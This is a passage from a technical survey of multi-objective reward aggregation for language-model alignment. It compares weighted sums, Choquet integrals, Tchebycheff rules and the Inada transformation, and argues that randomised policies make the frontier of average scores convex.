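In the first row, replacing weighted sums with Choquet integrals adds about three solutions and leaves more than 1,600 unreachable. Across all the knapsack classes, it adds between one and five. The gains are small because the kink lies on the line of equal scores. Any extra solution must lie between the two neighbouring supported solutions on either side of that line, and this gap is narrow because the frontier has dozens of supported solutions.

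The hard spanning-tree instances are built to have many Pareto-optimal solutions in the middle of the frontier, far from any supported one. On these instances, weighted sums found nothing in the middle, and Choquet integrals added about ten solutions. So the benefit depends heavily on whether the frontier has a large dent where the two scores are about equal.

Reachability can also be a weak property. In a twelve-point example from the same paper, (10, 12) is reachable under only one capacity, a = 0 and b = 1/2, where it ties with (13, 11) and (9, 13).

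Lust and Rolland also asked how often the choice of capacity matters. For one knapsack instance and one hard spanning tree instance, they went through the possible values of a and b. About 75% of the capacities selected a solution that some weighted sum also selects, and other instances gave similar results. They concluded that with two objectives there is little reason to fit a capacity.

That 75% is close to the lowest figure possible. *Choquet integral versus weighted sum in multicriteria decision contexts* (Lust, 2015) shows that with two criteria, a capacity drawn uniformly at random has at most a 25% chance of selecting an unsupported option. The kink explains this limit. Let w be the weight on helpfulness at which the two supported options on either side of the line of equal scores tie. An unsupported option can be the sole winner only if a is below w and b is below 1 − w. The chance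 of drawing such a capacity is w(1 − w), which is at most 1/4.

For the six options above, w is 2/7, so the limit is about 20%. The actual chance is less than 1%, because (6, 20) wins only when b is between 4/7 and 2/3 and a is at most 1/6. The chance depends mostly on whether the list contains a good balanced option. If (10, 16) improved to (16, 16), which is still just below the line from (2, 22) to (22, 14), the chance would rise to 17.5%.

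### More objectives

With more objectives, a Choquet integral has more places to bend. Lust and Rolland used a heuristic on random knapsack problems to generate sets of 3,000 options, none of which dominated another, with two to seven objectives:

| Objectives | Weighted sum | Choquet | Share of Choquet options that no weighted sum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 123 | 128 | 4% |
| 3 | 184 | 240 | 23% |
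| 4 | 240 | 380 | 37% |
| 5 | 282 | 485 | 42% |
| 6 | 408 | 676 | 40% |
| 7 | 528 | 1,016 | 48% |

With three objectives, as in the case of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, the weighted sum can select 184 options. The Choquet integral can select those and 56 more, but neither method can select the other 2,760. With seven objectives, the Choquet integral can select nearly twice as many options as the weighted sum. The options come from knapsack problems, so the proportions could be quite different for a language model's responses.

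Lust's follow-up measured the chance that a random capacity selects an unsupported option when the set of options is the most favourable to the Choquet integral. In such a set, the only supported options are perfect on one criterion and score zero on the rest, and the unsupported options score just below the averages of these options. The chance is 44% for three criteria, 66% for four, 87% for five and more than 99% for eight.

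This chance falls quickly on less favourable lists. With six criteria, six supported options and 400 unsupported ones, it was 91%, and adding a single supported option cut it to 43%. With three criteria and about 400 unsupported options, it fell from about 42% to 30% as Lust added supported ones. Lust advises care in using the Choquet integral when there are at least four criteria, some supported options beyond the extremes and few unsupported ones. These percentages describe how much of the space of capacities makes a difference. A developer would choose a capacity deliberately, so the percentages don't predict what a particular reward would do.

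Restricting the capacity to be 2-additive can reduce the set of options it can select. The proof for any number of objectives puts mass on sets of three or more objectives, which a 2-additive capacity doesn't allow. Lust and Rolland's *2-additive Choquet optimal solutions in multiobjective optimization problems* gives a similar test that compares each score with just one earlier score. Passing the test guarantees that some 2-additive capacity selects the option, but some options that such a capacity can select fail it. With four objectives, an exact check found that 2-additive capacities could select 140 of 250 options in one set and 200 of 500 in another. The best version of the test found 139 and 196 of these. The experiments don't include counts for general capacities on the same sets, so they don't show how many options the restriction rules out.

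### The cost of finding the winner

Scoring one response takes little computation, since it only requires sorting a few numbers. Searching a huge set of possible solutions for the best one, or for every reachable one, takes much more.

For the hard spanning trees with 30 points, Lust and Rolland's program took 3 milliseconds to find all the weighted-sum solutions and about 25 minutes to find the Choquet ones. For 100-point grid networks, the times were 0.05 seconds and six hours. Their method has to search each side of the line of equal scores separately. A simple greedy algorithm finds the best spanning tree for a weighted sum, but it doesn't work when the tree must also stay on one side of the line. That constraint makes the problem NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

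The search is easier when the options are already in a list. For each option, a linear program can check whether any capacity ranks it first. With 3,000 options and seven objectives, the linear programs took under two minutes. The running-minimum method took 78 minutes because it must consider all 5,040 orders of the objectives. It was faster with five objectives or fewer.

Optimising the Choquet integral for a single supermodular capacity can also be fast. The integral is then the minimum of a set of weighted sums, one for each order of the objectives, but Martin and Perny's method rarely needs many of them. It starts with one weighted sum, finds the best solution, and sorts that solution's scores. If the minimum of the weighted sums used so far is higher than the solution's integral, it adds the weighted sum for the sorted order and repeats. On knapsack problems with 1,000 items and 500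 objectives, it took 57 seconds and added 24 weighted sums on average.

### A rule that reaches every Pareto-optimal option

The weighted Tchebycheff rule reaches the two options that no capacity could. It starts from an ideal point made of the best available score on each objective, here (24, 22), and measures how far each option falls short of it. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness:

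| Option | 0.2 × helpfulness shortfall | 0.8 × harmlessness shortfall | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 22) | 4.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| (6, 20) | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| (7, 18) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| (10, 16) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| (22, 14) | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| (24, 8) | 0.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Option (7, 18) wins. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 select (10, 16) instead.

*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) states the general result that some set of weights selects an option exactly when no other option is strictly better on every objective. This includes every Pareto-optimal option, but also some inferior ones that tie with a better option. For example, an option at (7, 17.8) would have the same largest weighted shortfall as (7, 18), 3.4, although (7, 18) is better. If the winner is unique, it is Pareto-optimal. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*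 (2026) describes the Tchebycheff rule as the limit, as p goes to infinity, of a family of scalarisations that raise the weighted shortfalls to a power p and add them. The weighted sum is the case p = 1.

This is consistent with Lust and Rolland's theorem because the rule rescales the scores. Minimising the largest weighted shortfall is the same as maximising the smaller of 0.2(h − 24) and 0.8(s − 22). The minimum is an ordinary Choquet integral, applied here to rescaled scores. Rescaling moves the corner off the line h = s, and changing the weights can move it next to any option.

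The Choquet integral can't select some Pareto-optimal options because the common scale is held fixed. If developers may rescale each objective freely, even the plain minimum can reach every Pareto-optimal option, and they don't need a capacity. But if 16 for helpfulness is meant to be as good as 16 for harmlessness, rescaling changes which levels of the two objectives count as equally good. No capacity can then select (7, 18), so developers who think it is the best option have reason to doubt either the scale or the Choquet form.

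The maximum in the Tchebycheff rule also has a corner, which makes the rule awkward to use with gradient descent, as *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* points out. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a smoothed version of the rule to train reinforcement learning agents on simulated city planning tasks, including some with dented frontiers.

Being able to select more trade-offs than a weighted sum can is useful only if the available options involve a trade-off. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the Tchebycheff rule to improve the software around AI agents and found very narrow frontiers on its benchmarks. On one benchmark, early rounds of the search produced only two versions that didn't dominate each other. By the last round, a single version was best on both objectives, so any weighted sum would have selected it too.

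## Randomised responses and average scores in RLHF

In Lust and Rolland's experiments, the decision maker had to pick a single solution. A language model instead gives every possible response a probability, and RLHF maximises the average reward over those probabilities. Randomising between responses fills in every dent in the frontier of average scores, so the case for a Choquet reward depends on whether average scores are what we should judge.

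### Average scores form a convex set

Take a single prompt and write π(y) for the probability of response y. The policy's average score on objective i is

r̄ᵢ(π) = Σ_y π(y) · rᵢ(y)

Using policy π₁ with probability t and policy π₂ otherwise gives another policy, t·π₁ + (1 − t)·π₂. Its average scores are t times those of π₁ plus 1 − t times those of π₂. So every point on the line segment between two attainable sets of averages is also attainable, which means the attainable set is convex. One model is enough for this, because a model that writes one token at a time can in principle produce any distribution over responses of limited length. Averaging over many prompts keeps the set convex.

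Every Pareto-optimal set of average scores is therefore supported. With finitely many possible responses, an option is unsupported only if some weighted average of other options scores higher on every objective. When the options are policies, randomising among them achieves that weighted average, so an unsupported policy cannot be Pareto-optimal.

In the locked-phone example, a policy that always gives response B, the balanced advice, averages (5, 5, 6). A policy that flips a coin between A (full instructions) and C (nearly a refusal) averages (5.5, 5.5, 7), so always giving B is not Pareto-optimal among policies, even though B is Pareto-optimal among responses. The frontier of average scores is the straight line from A to C.

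Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, proved the same result for problems with many steps, which are harder because changing the action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches the others. They write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the attainable values form irregular shapes, and that this was the main reason weighted sums were thought too weak. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, add that with finitely many states and actions, the set of attainable values is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises the weighted sum for some strictly positive weights, so it counts as supported even under the stricter definition. They also show that this can fail when policies must be deterministic.

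### Ties and the KL penalty

Weighted sums reach every point on the line from A to C, but no choice of weights makes a point in the middle the only best one. A and C tie when 7 times the weight on helpfulness equals 9 times the weight on harmlessness, and every mixture of the two then gets the same total. At any other weights, either A or C gets a higher total than the other and than every mixture of the two.

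Qiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). They prefer the Tchebycheff rule, whose weights can single out each mixture. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that with a weighted sum, a tiny rounding error in the weights puts all the probability on one action, and even the exact weights would yield an arbitrary mixture. They therefore add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward, which favours spreading probability across actions.

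The KL penalty in RLHF is a term of this kind. For any per-response reward R, the policy that maximises E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) is

π_R(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective for one prompt:

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_R)

Only the last term depends on π, and the objective is highest when its KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π_R. Each set of weights therefore gives exactly one policy.

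Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, prove that sweeping the weights traces the whole frontier in a setting that includes RLHF, where each objective is an average score minus the KL penalty. They also explain why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced policies. In the phone example, suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, β is 0.5, and honesty has no weight. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.625 raises A's share of the combined probability of A and C from 12% to 88%. A developer who tried only weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would miss nearly all the intermediate policies and might think them unreachable. SURF estimates how fast the frontier point moves as the weight changes, then places more weights where it moves quickly.

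### Two orders of aggregation

With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the developer combines the scores of each response and then averages, or averages each objective and then combines. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes both forms as a single equation, with a regulariser such as the KL penalty subtracted from each. A Choquet integral gives different results in the two orders:

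| | Coin flip between A and C | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores | (5.5, 5.5, 7) | (5, 5, 6) |
| Per-response aggregation | (4.50 + 4.75) / 2 = 4.625 | 5.35 |
| Aggregation of averages | 5.5 + 1.5 × 0.35 = 6.025 | 5.35 |

Aggregating each response's scores before averaging ranks B above the coin flip. Averaging the scores first reverses this ranking and treats the coin flip as fully balanced, although neither of its responses is balanced.

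Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call these orders expected scalarised returns (ESR) and scalarised expected returns (SER). For a utility function u and a vector of returns G, ESR maximises E[u(G)] and SER maximises u(E[G]). Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe a third option that applies u to the reward at every time step and then sums the results. This is equivalent to ESR when the whole response is one step, as in ordinary RLHF, but the two can differ over a long conversation.

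If u is concave, the average of the utilities is never higher than the utility of the averages. It is never lower if u is convex, and can be higher or lower for other functions. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three objectives, where utility is twice the first minus the product of the other two. One action gives rewards of (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both have a utility of 9. Their average, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of 5. Another action always gives (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7, so it is better by the utility of the averages but worse by the average of the utilities.

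They then trained agents that stored only the average payoff of each action. With learning rates up to 0.7, all but one of the trials ended on the action that is worse under ESR. Standard RLHF avoids this mistake because the reward model scores a complete response before any averaging. A developer who replaces the weighted sum in an RLHF program with a Choquet integral therefore gets per-response aggregation automatically. To aggregate averages instead, the developer has to estimate them as the policy changes.

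### Aggregating averages leads back to a weighted sum

A Choquet integral of averages can't select any policy that weighted sums miss. Suppose a developer maximises Ch(r̄₁, …, r̄ₚ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the Choquet integral, so this is the same as maximising Ch(u₁, …, uₚ), where

uᵢ = r̄ᵢ(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence of a mixture is never higher than the average of the divergences of its parts. A mixture's u-values are therefore at least as high as the average of its parts' u-values. If some weighted average of other policies' u-values beat the winner's on every objective, the corresponding mixture would beat it too and would have a higher Choquet integral, which is a contradiction. So some non-negative weights that add up to 1 select the winner:

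Σ wᵢuᵢ = Σ wᵢr̄ᵢ − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

This is the ordinary weighted-sum objective, with the same β.

The proof works for every capacity. A supermodular capacity also makes the integral concave, so the objective has a single peak in the space of policies. Vamplew and colleagues describe one such aggregate, the generalised Gini welfare function, an ordered weighted average with the largest weight on the lowest score. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that randomised policies can reach outcomes under this function that deterministic ones cannot. The same happens in the phone example, where the best deterministic policy gets 5.35 and the coin flip gets 6.025 when average scores are aggregated.

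The result still holds in the phone example, even though the capacity there is not supermodular, because harmlessness and honesty are substitutes. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, maximising the Choquet integral of averages gives a policy that chooses A 44% of the time, B 11% and C 44%. A weighted sum with weights of about 0.366 on helpfulness, 0.284 on harmlessness and 0.350 on honesty scores A and C at 6.025 each and B at 5.35, which gives exactly the same policy.

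Aggregating averages may still be useful for choosing the weights. The developer can specify how balanced the averages should be and let an algorithm find weights that achieve that balance.

### Per-response aggregation leads somewhere new

Per-response aggregation uses each response's Choquet total as the reward in the closed form. With the same reference and β, the probabilities are proportional to exp(4.50/0.5), exp(5.35/0.5) and exp(4.75/0.5), which gives 12% for A, 67% for B and 20% for C.

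No weighted sum gives this policy for any β, because B's weighted total is always below the average of A's and C's. With a uniform reference, the closed-form solution then gives B a probability below √(π(A) · π(C)), and therefore below one third.

However, some weighted-sum policies do better on every average score while staying closer to the reference model. Here is one, with weights of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20 on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and the same β:

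| | Per-response Choquet | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, B, C | 12%, 67%, 20% | 37%, 13%, 50% |
| Average helpfulness | 4.88 | 4.95 |
| Average harmlessness | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| Average honesty | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Average of the lower of helpfulness and harmlessness | 3.90 | 2.02 |
| Average Choquet total | 5.12 | 4.74 |

If KL counts as one more objective, the convexity argument implies that for any policy a per-response Choquet reward produces, some weighted-sum policy matches or beats it on every average score and on KL. The weighted-sum policy may need a different β.

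Training with the Choquet reward lowers average helpfulness and honesty from their starting values under the uniform reference, which averages 5.33 for helpfulness, 5.33 for harmlessness and 6.67 for honesty. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a rule that predicts this. A small training step raises an objective's average if its scores have a positive covariance with the reward across the model's current responses, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. Under the uniform reference, the covariance with the Choquet total is −0.37 for helpfulness, +0.29 for harmlessness and −0.16 for honesty.

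In return, most users now receive a response that is at least moderately helpful and moderately harmless, as the last two rows of the table show. The positive form of this capacity makes the exchange explicit, because it is a weighted sum of a longer list of scores that includes min(helpfulness, harmlessness) for each response. If the developer counts that minimum as a separate objective, the weighted-sum policy no longer beats the Choquet policy on every objective. The per-response Choquet reward is then an ordinary weighted sum over more objectives, and the frontier of their averages is also convex.

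### Which order is right?

The usual argument for per-response aggregation is that each user receives one response. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues compare this to a patient choosing a treatment, who cares about their own outcome, not the average over all patients. Someone who asks about a locked phone gets either A or C from the coin flip and doesn't benefit from the response another user gets. Likewise, if A would help a thief, giving C to other users doesn't undo the harm.

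*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) objects to compensation within a single response, where several slightly positive scores can hide a critically low one, such as a score for political bias in an answer about an election. Aggregating averages can also hide a terrible score on one prompt, because a good score on another can make up for it. In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare whole distributions of returns rather than only their averages, and argue that preferences over distributions matter in applications such as autonomous driving.

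A developer, however, answers millions of requests and may reasonably care about averages across them. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and wants good average power use, throughput and latency, but has no reason to want these balanced for each video. A developer might similarly have a limit on the total harm its model causes, or a target for how often it refuses. If the harmlessness score measures expected harm, so that two responses at 5 do as much harm as one at 0 and one at 10, only the average matters. A per-response Choquet reward would then sacrifice helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty for a balance within each response that benefits nobody.

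The main question is whether the scores really add up across users in this way. The scores in the phone example don't settle it, and neither does a Bradley-Terry model, which learns only which of two responses raters prefer. A developer who objects to the coin flip because half of the users get full instructions has a preference about individual responses and should express it in how those responses are scored.

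Some developers may need to control both individual responses and the average across them. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company assigning three workers to tasks with different levels of toxic exposure. One large dose can injure a worker immediately, and small doses can add up over months, so the employer has to limit both. They argue that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time. For a language model, the developer could use a per-response reward to discourage dangerous answers and adjust the reward's weights to keep the overall refusal rate acceptable.

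### Where the convexity argument stops

Some deployed models always give the response they consider most probable. Such a model can't randomise between A and C on a single prompt. It chooses one response from a fixed list, so the results on finite lists apply again. In the phone example, the per-response Choquet policy would always answer B, and no weighted-sum policy with a uniform reference would do so. The difference shrinks over many prompts, at least for average scores, because a deterministic model can give the equivalent of A on half of a set of similar prompts and the equivalent of C on the rest.

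The proof also assumes that the developer can choose any policy. A network of limited size can represent only some policies, and a mixture of two of them may not be among these, so the set of attainable average scores may not be convex. Sending each request at random to one of two trained models would reach the missing averages between their scores, but it would require running both models. Averaging the two models' parameters would not reliably do the same, because the resulting network may not produce a mixture of their responses.

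Training may also stop well short of the best policy. Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining objectives on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth, PAMA, failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, only the plain weighted sum had this problem, although PAMA failed again. At 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell on every model except Qwen3-8B-Base.

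A non-convex frontier is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the eight methods that lost accuracy on the Qwen2.5 model included a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule, which can reach non-convex parts of a frontier. Lu and Jiang suggest that training stalls near solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially when the model assigns a low probability to the best response. Their method keeps a weighted sum but raises an objective's weight when that objective's covariance with the training signal falls too low. Its final accuracy on MATH-500 was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for fixed weights.

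### Claims of non-convex frontiers in language models

Several recent papers say that weighted sums fail in language model alignment because the frontier is non-convex. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) states that a weighted sum "cannot reach optimal points on non-convex regions" whatever the weights, and cites a source for this. The geometry is correct, but it doesn't show that the average scores of language models have such regions. The paper also credits PAMA with recently addressing the problem, which is hard to reconcile with PAMA's failures in Lu and Jiang's experiments.

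Lu and colleagues, in their work on dynamic reward weighting, claim more specifically that no fixed weights can find the best trade-offs, because online reinforcement learning creates highly non-linear and non-convex mappings from a model's parameters to its objectives. But the frontier can be straight even when the mapping is non-linear. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ and gives A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and C otherwise. Its average scores are non-linear functions of θ, but they still lie on the straight line between A and C. The non-linearity can make training difficult without putting any trade-off beyond the reach of weighted sums.

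They cite earlier surveys, including *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), for the claim that weighted sums miss parts of the frontier. Lu, Herman and Yu had listed the same guide among the works that assumed the frontier was irregularly shaped. The guide distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex hull, which is the part that positive weights can select. This distinction matters for deterministic policies.

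Lu and colleagues measured accuracy, response length and clarity, mainly for Qwen3-8B, and compared their methods with baselines that used three fixed sets of weights. One of their methods multiplies the reward by a larger factor whenever the latest version of the model extends the frontier found so far. With GRPO training and weights that favoured accuracy, this method averaged 85.0% accuracy, 619 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, compared with 83.2%, 701 tokens and 0.962 for the fixed-weight baseline. Results for the other weights were more mixed, and with equal weights the method was slightly less accurate than the baseline.

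These gains are real, but they aren't evidence of a dent. The method multiplies the weighted sum by one factor, so the ratios between the weights never change. The other method does change the weights, and its reported frontiers beat all the baselines on every objective. If the baselines had maximised their weighted sums, no attainable policy could beat them on every objective, so fixed-weight training probably stopped short of its optimum. Differences between training rewards and test results may also contribute, since the training reward for conciseness was pass or fail and the reported result was the number of tokens.

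To test for dents, one could look for a trained model that no fixed-weight model beats on every objective, but that lies below the line between two fixed-weight models. Sending each request at random to one of those two would then give better average scores than the trained model. Finding such a case would illustrate the limits of a single network, but the developer would still have to decide whether choosing between two models at random is acceptable.

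### Projection Optimization

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, trained language models with a nonlinear aggregate and came close to testing the two orders against each other. Their aggregate is a weighted p-norm, (Σ αᵢrᵢᵖ)^(1/p) with p ≤ 1. It is a weighted sum at p = 1, emphasises low scores more as p falls, and becomes the minimum at p = −∞. The introduction defines the p-norm for each response, but the algorithm applies it to the vector of expected rewards, each with the KL penalty subtracted, so the algorithm uses aggregation of averages.

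The method starts with a target set of all score vectors whose p-norm is at least some level c. It builds on Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem. Paxton (2026) explains in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem gives the conditions under which a player who receives vector payoffs can steer their running average towards a convex set. In each round, the player finds the point in the set nearest to the average and acts to move the average towards it.

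In Xiong and Singh's version, the direction becomes the weights of an ordinary weighted sum. This is convenient because the closed form lets them build the policy for any weighted sum from policies trained on single objectives:

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ · π₂(y | x)^w₂ · …

They started from Llama 2 7B, trained one policy each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and combined them during text generation. They then estimated the average scores from 100 samples, updated the weights and repeated the process seven times. Every policy this practical version produces is an approximate weighted-sum policy, as the convexity argument predicts. The abstract of *Projection Optimization* (ICML 2025) says that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one", but for average scores linear aggregation can reach such policies, and the only difficulty is that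 nobody knows the right weights beforehand.

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the distances from the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness were as follows, with lower being better:

| α for harmlessness (the rest for helpfulness) | Projection | MOD | Rewarded soups | Per-response p-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.971 | 0.555 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.666 | 1.459 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.078 | 1.314 |
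| 0.7 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 1.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 1.153 | 1.526 |

Rewarded soups averages the parameters of the single-objective models, and MOD combines their probabilities by the product formula. Both are meant for weighted sums, so neither is designed to reach this target set. The projection method also uses MOD but searches for weights that reach the target, so its advantage over MOD comes from better weights. For harmlessness and humour, the projection method and MOD were nearly equal at three of the five settings, and MOD was slightly closer at one of them (0.572 against 0.578).

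Two features of the experiment weaken the last column's apparently strong evidence against per-response aggregation. The distance depends on average scores, so it measures the per-response policy by a criterion the policy wasn't trained on. The p-norm also requires non-negative scores, and Xiong and Singh replaced every negative reward with zero. Slightly harmful and extremely harmful responses then receive the same harmlessness score, so training provides no signal to prefer the former. Xiong and Singh suggest that vanishing gradients may explain the poor results.

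Other comparisons were closer. When the goal was to raise the lower of two averages, the projection method did better than max-min RLHF for harmlessness and helpfulness, with a minimum of 0.034 against −0.135, but worse for harmlessness and humour, with 1.097 against 1.146. Xiong and Singh also tried to satisfy two groups of users with different aggregates, and compared their method with a reward that took the minimum of several terms for each response. This per-response reward came closer to the target in three of ten settings, even though the target was again defined on averages. None of these tests measured how many individual responses were acceptable on both objectives, which a per-response reward is meant to increase.

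## Two trained alternatives to the weighted sum: the Inada transformation and safe-completions

Nobody appears to have published an RLHF run that trains a language model on a general Choquet reward, which gives each group of objectives its own weight. Searches of arXiv and the wider web found none, but they could have missed a method that goes by another name, and companies don't publish every reward they use. For now, the best evidence comes from systems that partly resemble a Choquet reward.

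Two of the trained alternatives to the weighted sum have detailed results. The Inada transformation applies a nonlinear function to each score before adding them, and OpenAI's safe-completions training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score.

### The nearest published systems

Kazmierczak and colleagues trained their Choquet image classifier on correct labels, whereas RLHF trains a policy to produce responses that score well, including ones that score well because of errors in the reward.

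*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to RLHF. Its raters compare two responses on criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For each criterion, the method sorts the raters by how closely they agree with the consensus, then applies the weights of an ordered weighted average. A true ordered weighted average sorts the values themselves, so even this step isn't strictly a Choquet integral. The method then combines the criteria in a weighted sum that gives more weight to those on which raters agree, so it can't treat helpfulness and harmlessness as complements. The result determines how much each training example counts in direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on comparisons without reinforcement learning.

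Researchers have trained language models on special cases of the Choquet integral since at least 2024. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare responses on twelve principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle, then trained the language model on the combined scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The rules for combining scores included a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and a lower quantile, which are all Choquet integrals, as well as some that are not, such as the geometric mean.

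The choice of rule made no detectable difference when GPT-4-Turbo compared GPT-2-medium models trained with the different rules, although every model beat a baseline with a single preference model. The rules may have ranked most responses similarly. Williams found that the feedback on some principles was fairly strongly correlated, and a response that does well or badly on everything will get a similar rank from almost any rule. GPT-2-medium is also very small and may not have been able to produce responses that the rules would rank differently.

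When Williams fitted a weighted sum to human preferences, the score for avoiding sycophancy, which bears on honesty, got a negative weight because people had preferred the more sycophantic responses. A Choquet reward fitted to the same data could ignore sycophancy but not reward it, because a capacity never falls when an objective is added. *RIGA* (2023), which uses Choquet integrals to search for solutions that suit a decision maker, notes that this condition keeps the totals consistent with Pareto dominance.

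### The Inada transformation

Economists use the Inada conditions to describe how satisfaction grows with consumption. Each extra unit adds something, but less than the one before. The gain from another unit fades to nothing when someone has plenty and grows without limit when they have almost none. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues apply this idea to reward scores in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. For a score r, their transformation is

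IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1)  if r > τ

IRT(r) = b · (r − τ)  if r ≤ τ

where U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln c when γ = 1.

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score. The penalty factor b (β in the paper) sets how steeply the reward falls as the score drops below τ. The curvature γ sets how quickly further gains lose value above τ. With τ = 0, b = 1 and γ = 0, the formula returns the original score.

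The main experiment used τ = 0, b = 2 and γ = 1. With these values, raising a score from −1 to 0 adds 2 to the reward, raising it from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, and raising it from 9 to 10 adds 0.10. The slope below the threshold stays at 2 however low the score gets, so the transformation doesn't satisfy the last Inada condition.

The researchers transformed only the harmlessness score and added it to the unchanged helpfulness score. This is enough to select the balanced response in the locked-phone example, where A gives full instructions, B gives general advice and C nearly refuses. Here the threshold for harmlessness is 5, on the scale from 0 to 10:

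| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the three scores | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| Transformed harmlessness | −8.00 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| Helpfulness + transformed harmlessness + honesty | 8.00 | 11.00 | 10.79 |

B, which no weighted sum selects, now has the highest total, as it does for any threshold between about 2.9 and 5.1. A has the highest total below that range and C has it above, so the developer has to know roughly what harmlessness score counts as satisfactory. That is difficult with a Bradley-Terry reward model because its zero is arbitrary.

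The Inada reward favours B without any interaction between objectives. Whatever A's other scores are, one more point of harmlessness would raise its reward a lot because its harmlessness is low. In the Choquet calculation, the value of a point depends on how the scores compare with each other.

In an invented example, two responses have the same honesty score, but one scores 4 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness, while the other scores 8 and 4. With the Choquet capacity from the phone example, the more harmless response gets the higher reward if both score 0 for honesty (4.0 against 3.4), but the more helpful one does if both score 10 (6.9 against 6.3). With the Inada reward, honesty adds the same amount to both totals, so it can't change which is higher. Good results for the Inada method would therefore support transforming individual scores, but wouldn't show that developers need weights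 on groups of objectives.

### What the Gemma experiment found

The policy and both reward models started from Gemma 2B, a small Google model that had been fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. The reward models were trained on half of the training data in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Reinforcement learning used only prompts from the other half of the helpfulness data. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the trained model's responses with those of a baseline trained on the plain sum.

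The headline result is a win rate of 75% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. These figures leave out ties, as the 2026 workshop version of *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* explains more clearly. The judge declared a tie in 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. Putting the ties back in gives these shares of all comparisons:

| Settings | Harmlessness: win, tie, loss | Helpfulness: win, tie, loss |
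|---|---|---|
| Penalty and curvature (b = 2, γ = 1) | 34%, 55%, 11% | 42%, 19%, 39% |
| Curvature only (b = 1, γ = 1) | 16%, 82%, 2% | 4%, 45%, 51% |
| Penalty only (b = 2, γ = 0) | 31%, 52%, 17% | 50%, 16%, 34% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty. Without the curvature, the method is just a sum in which harmlessness counts double when it is below zero. The model trained this way still won many more comparisons than it lost on both objectives, and its helpfulness results were better than those of the full method.

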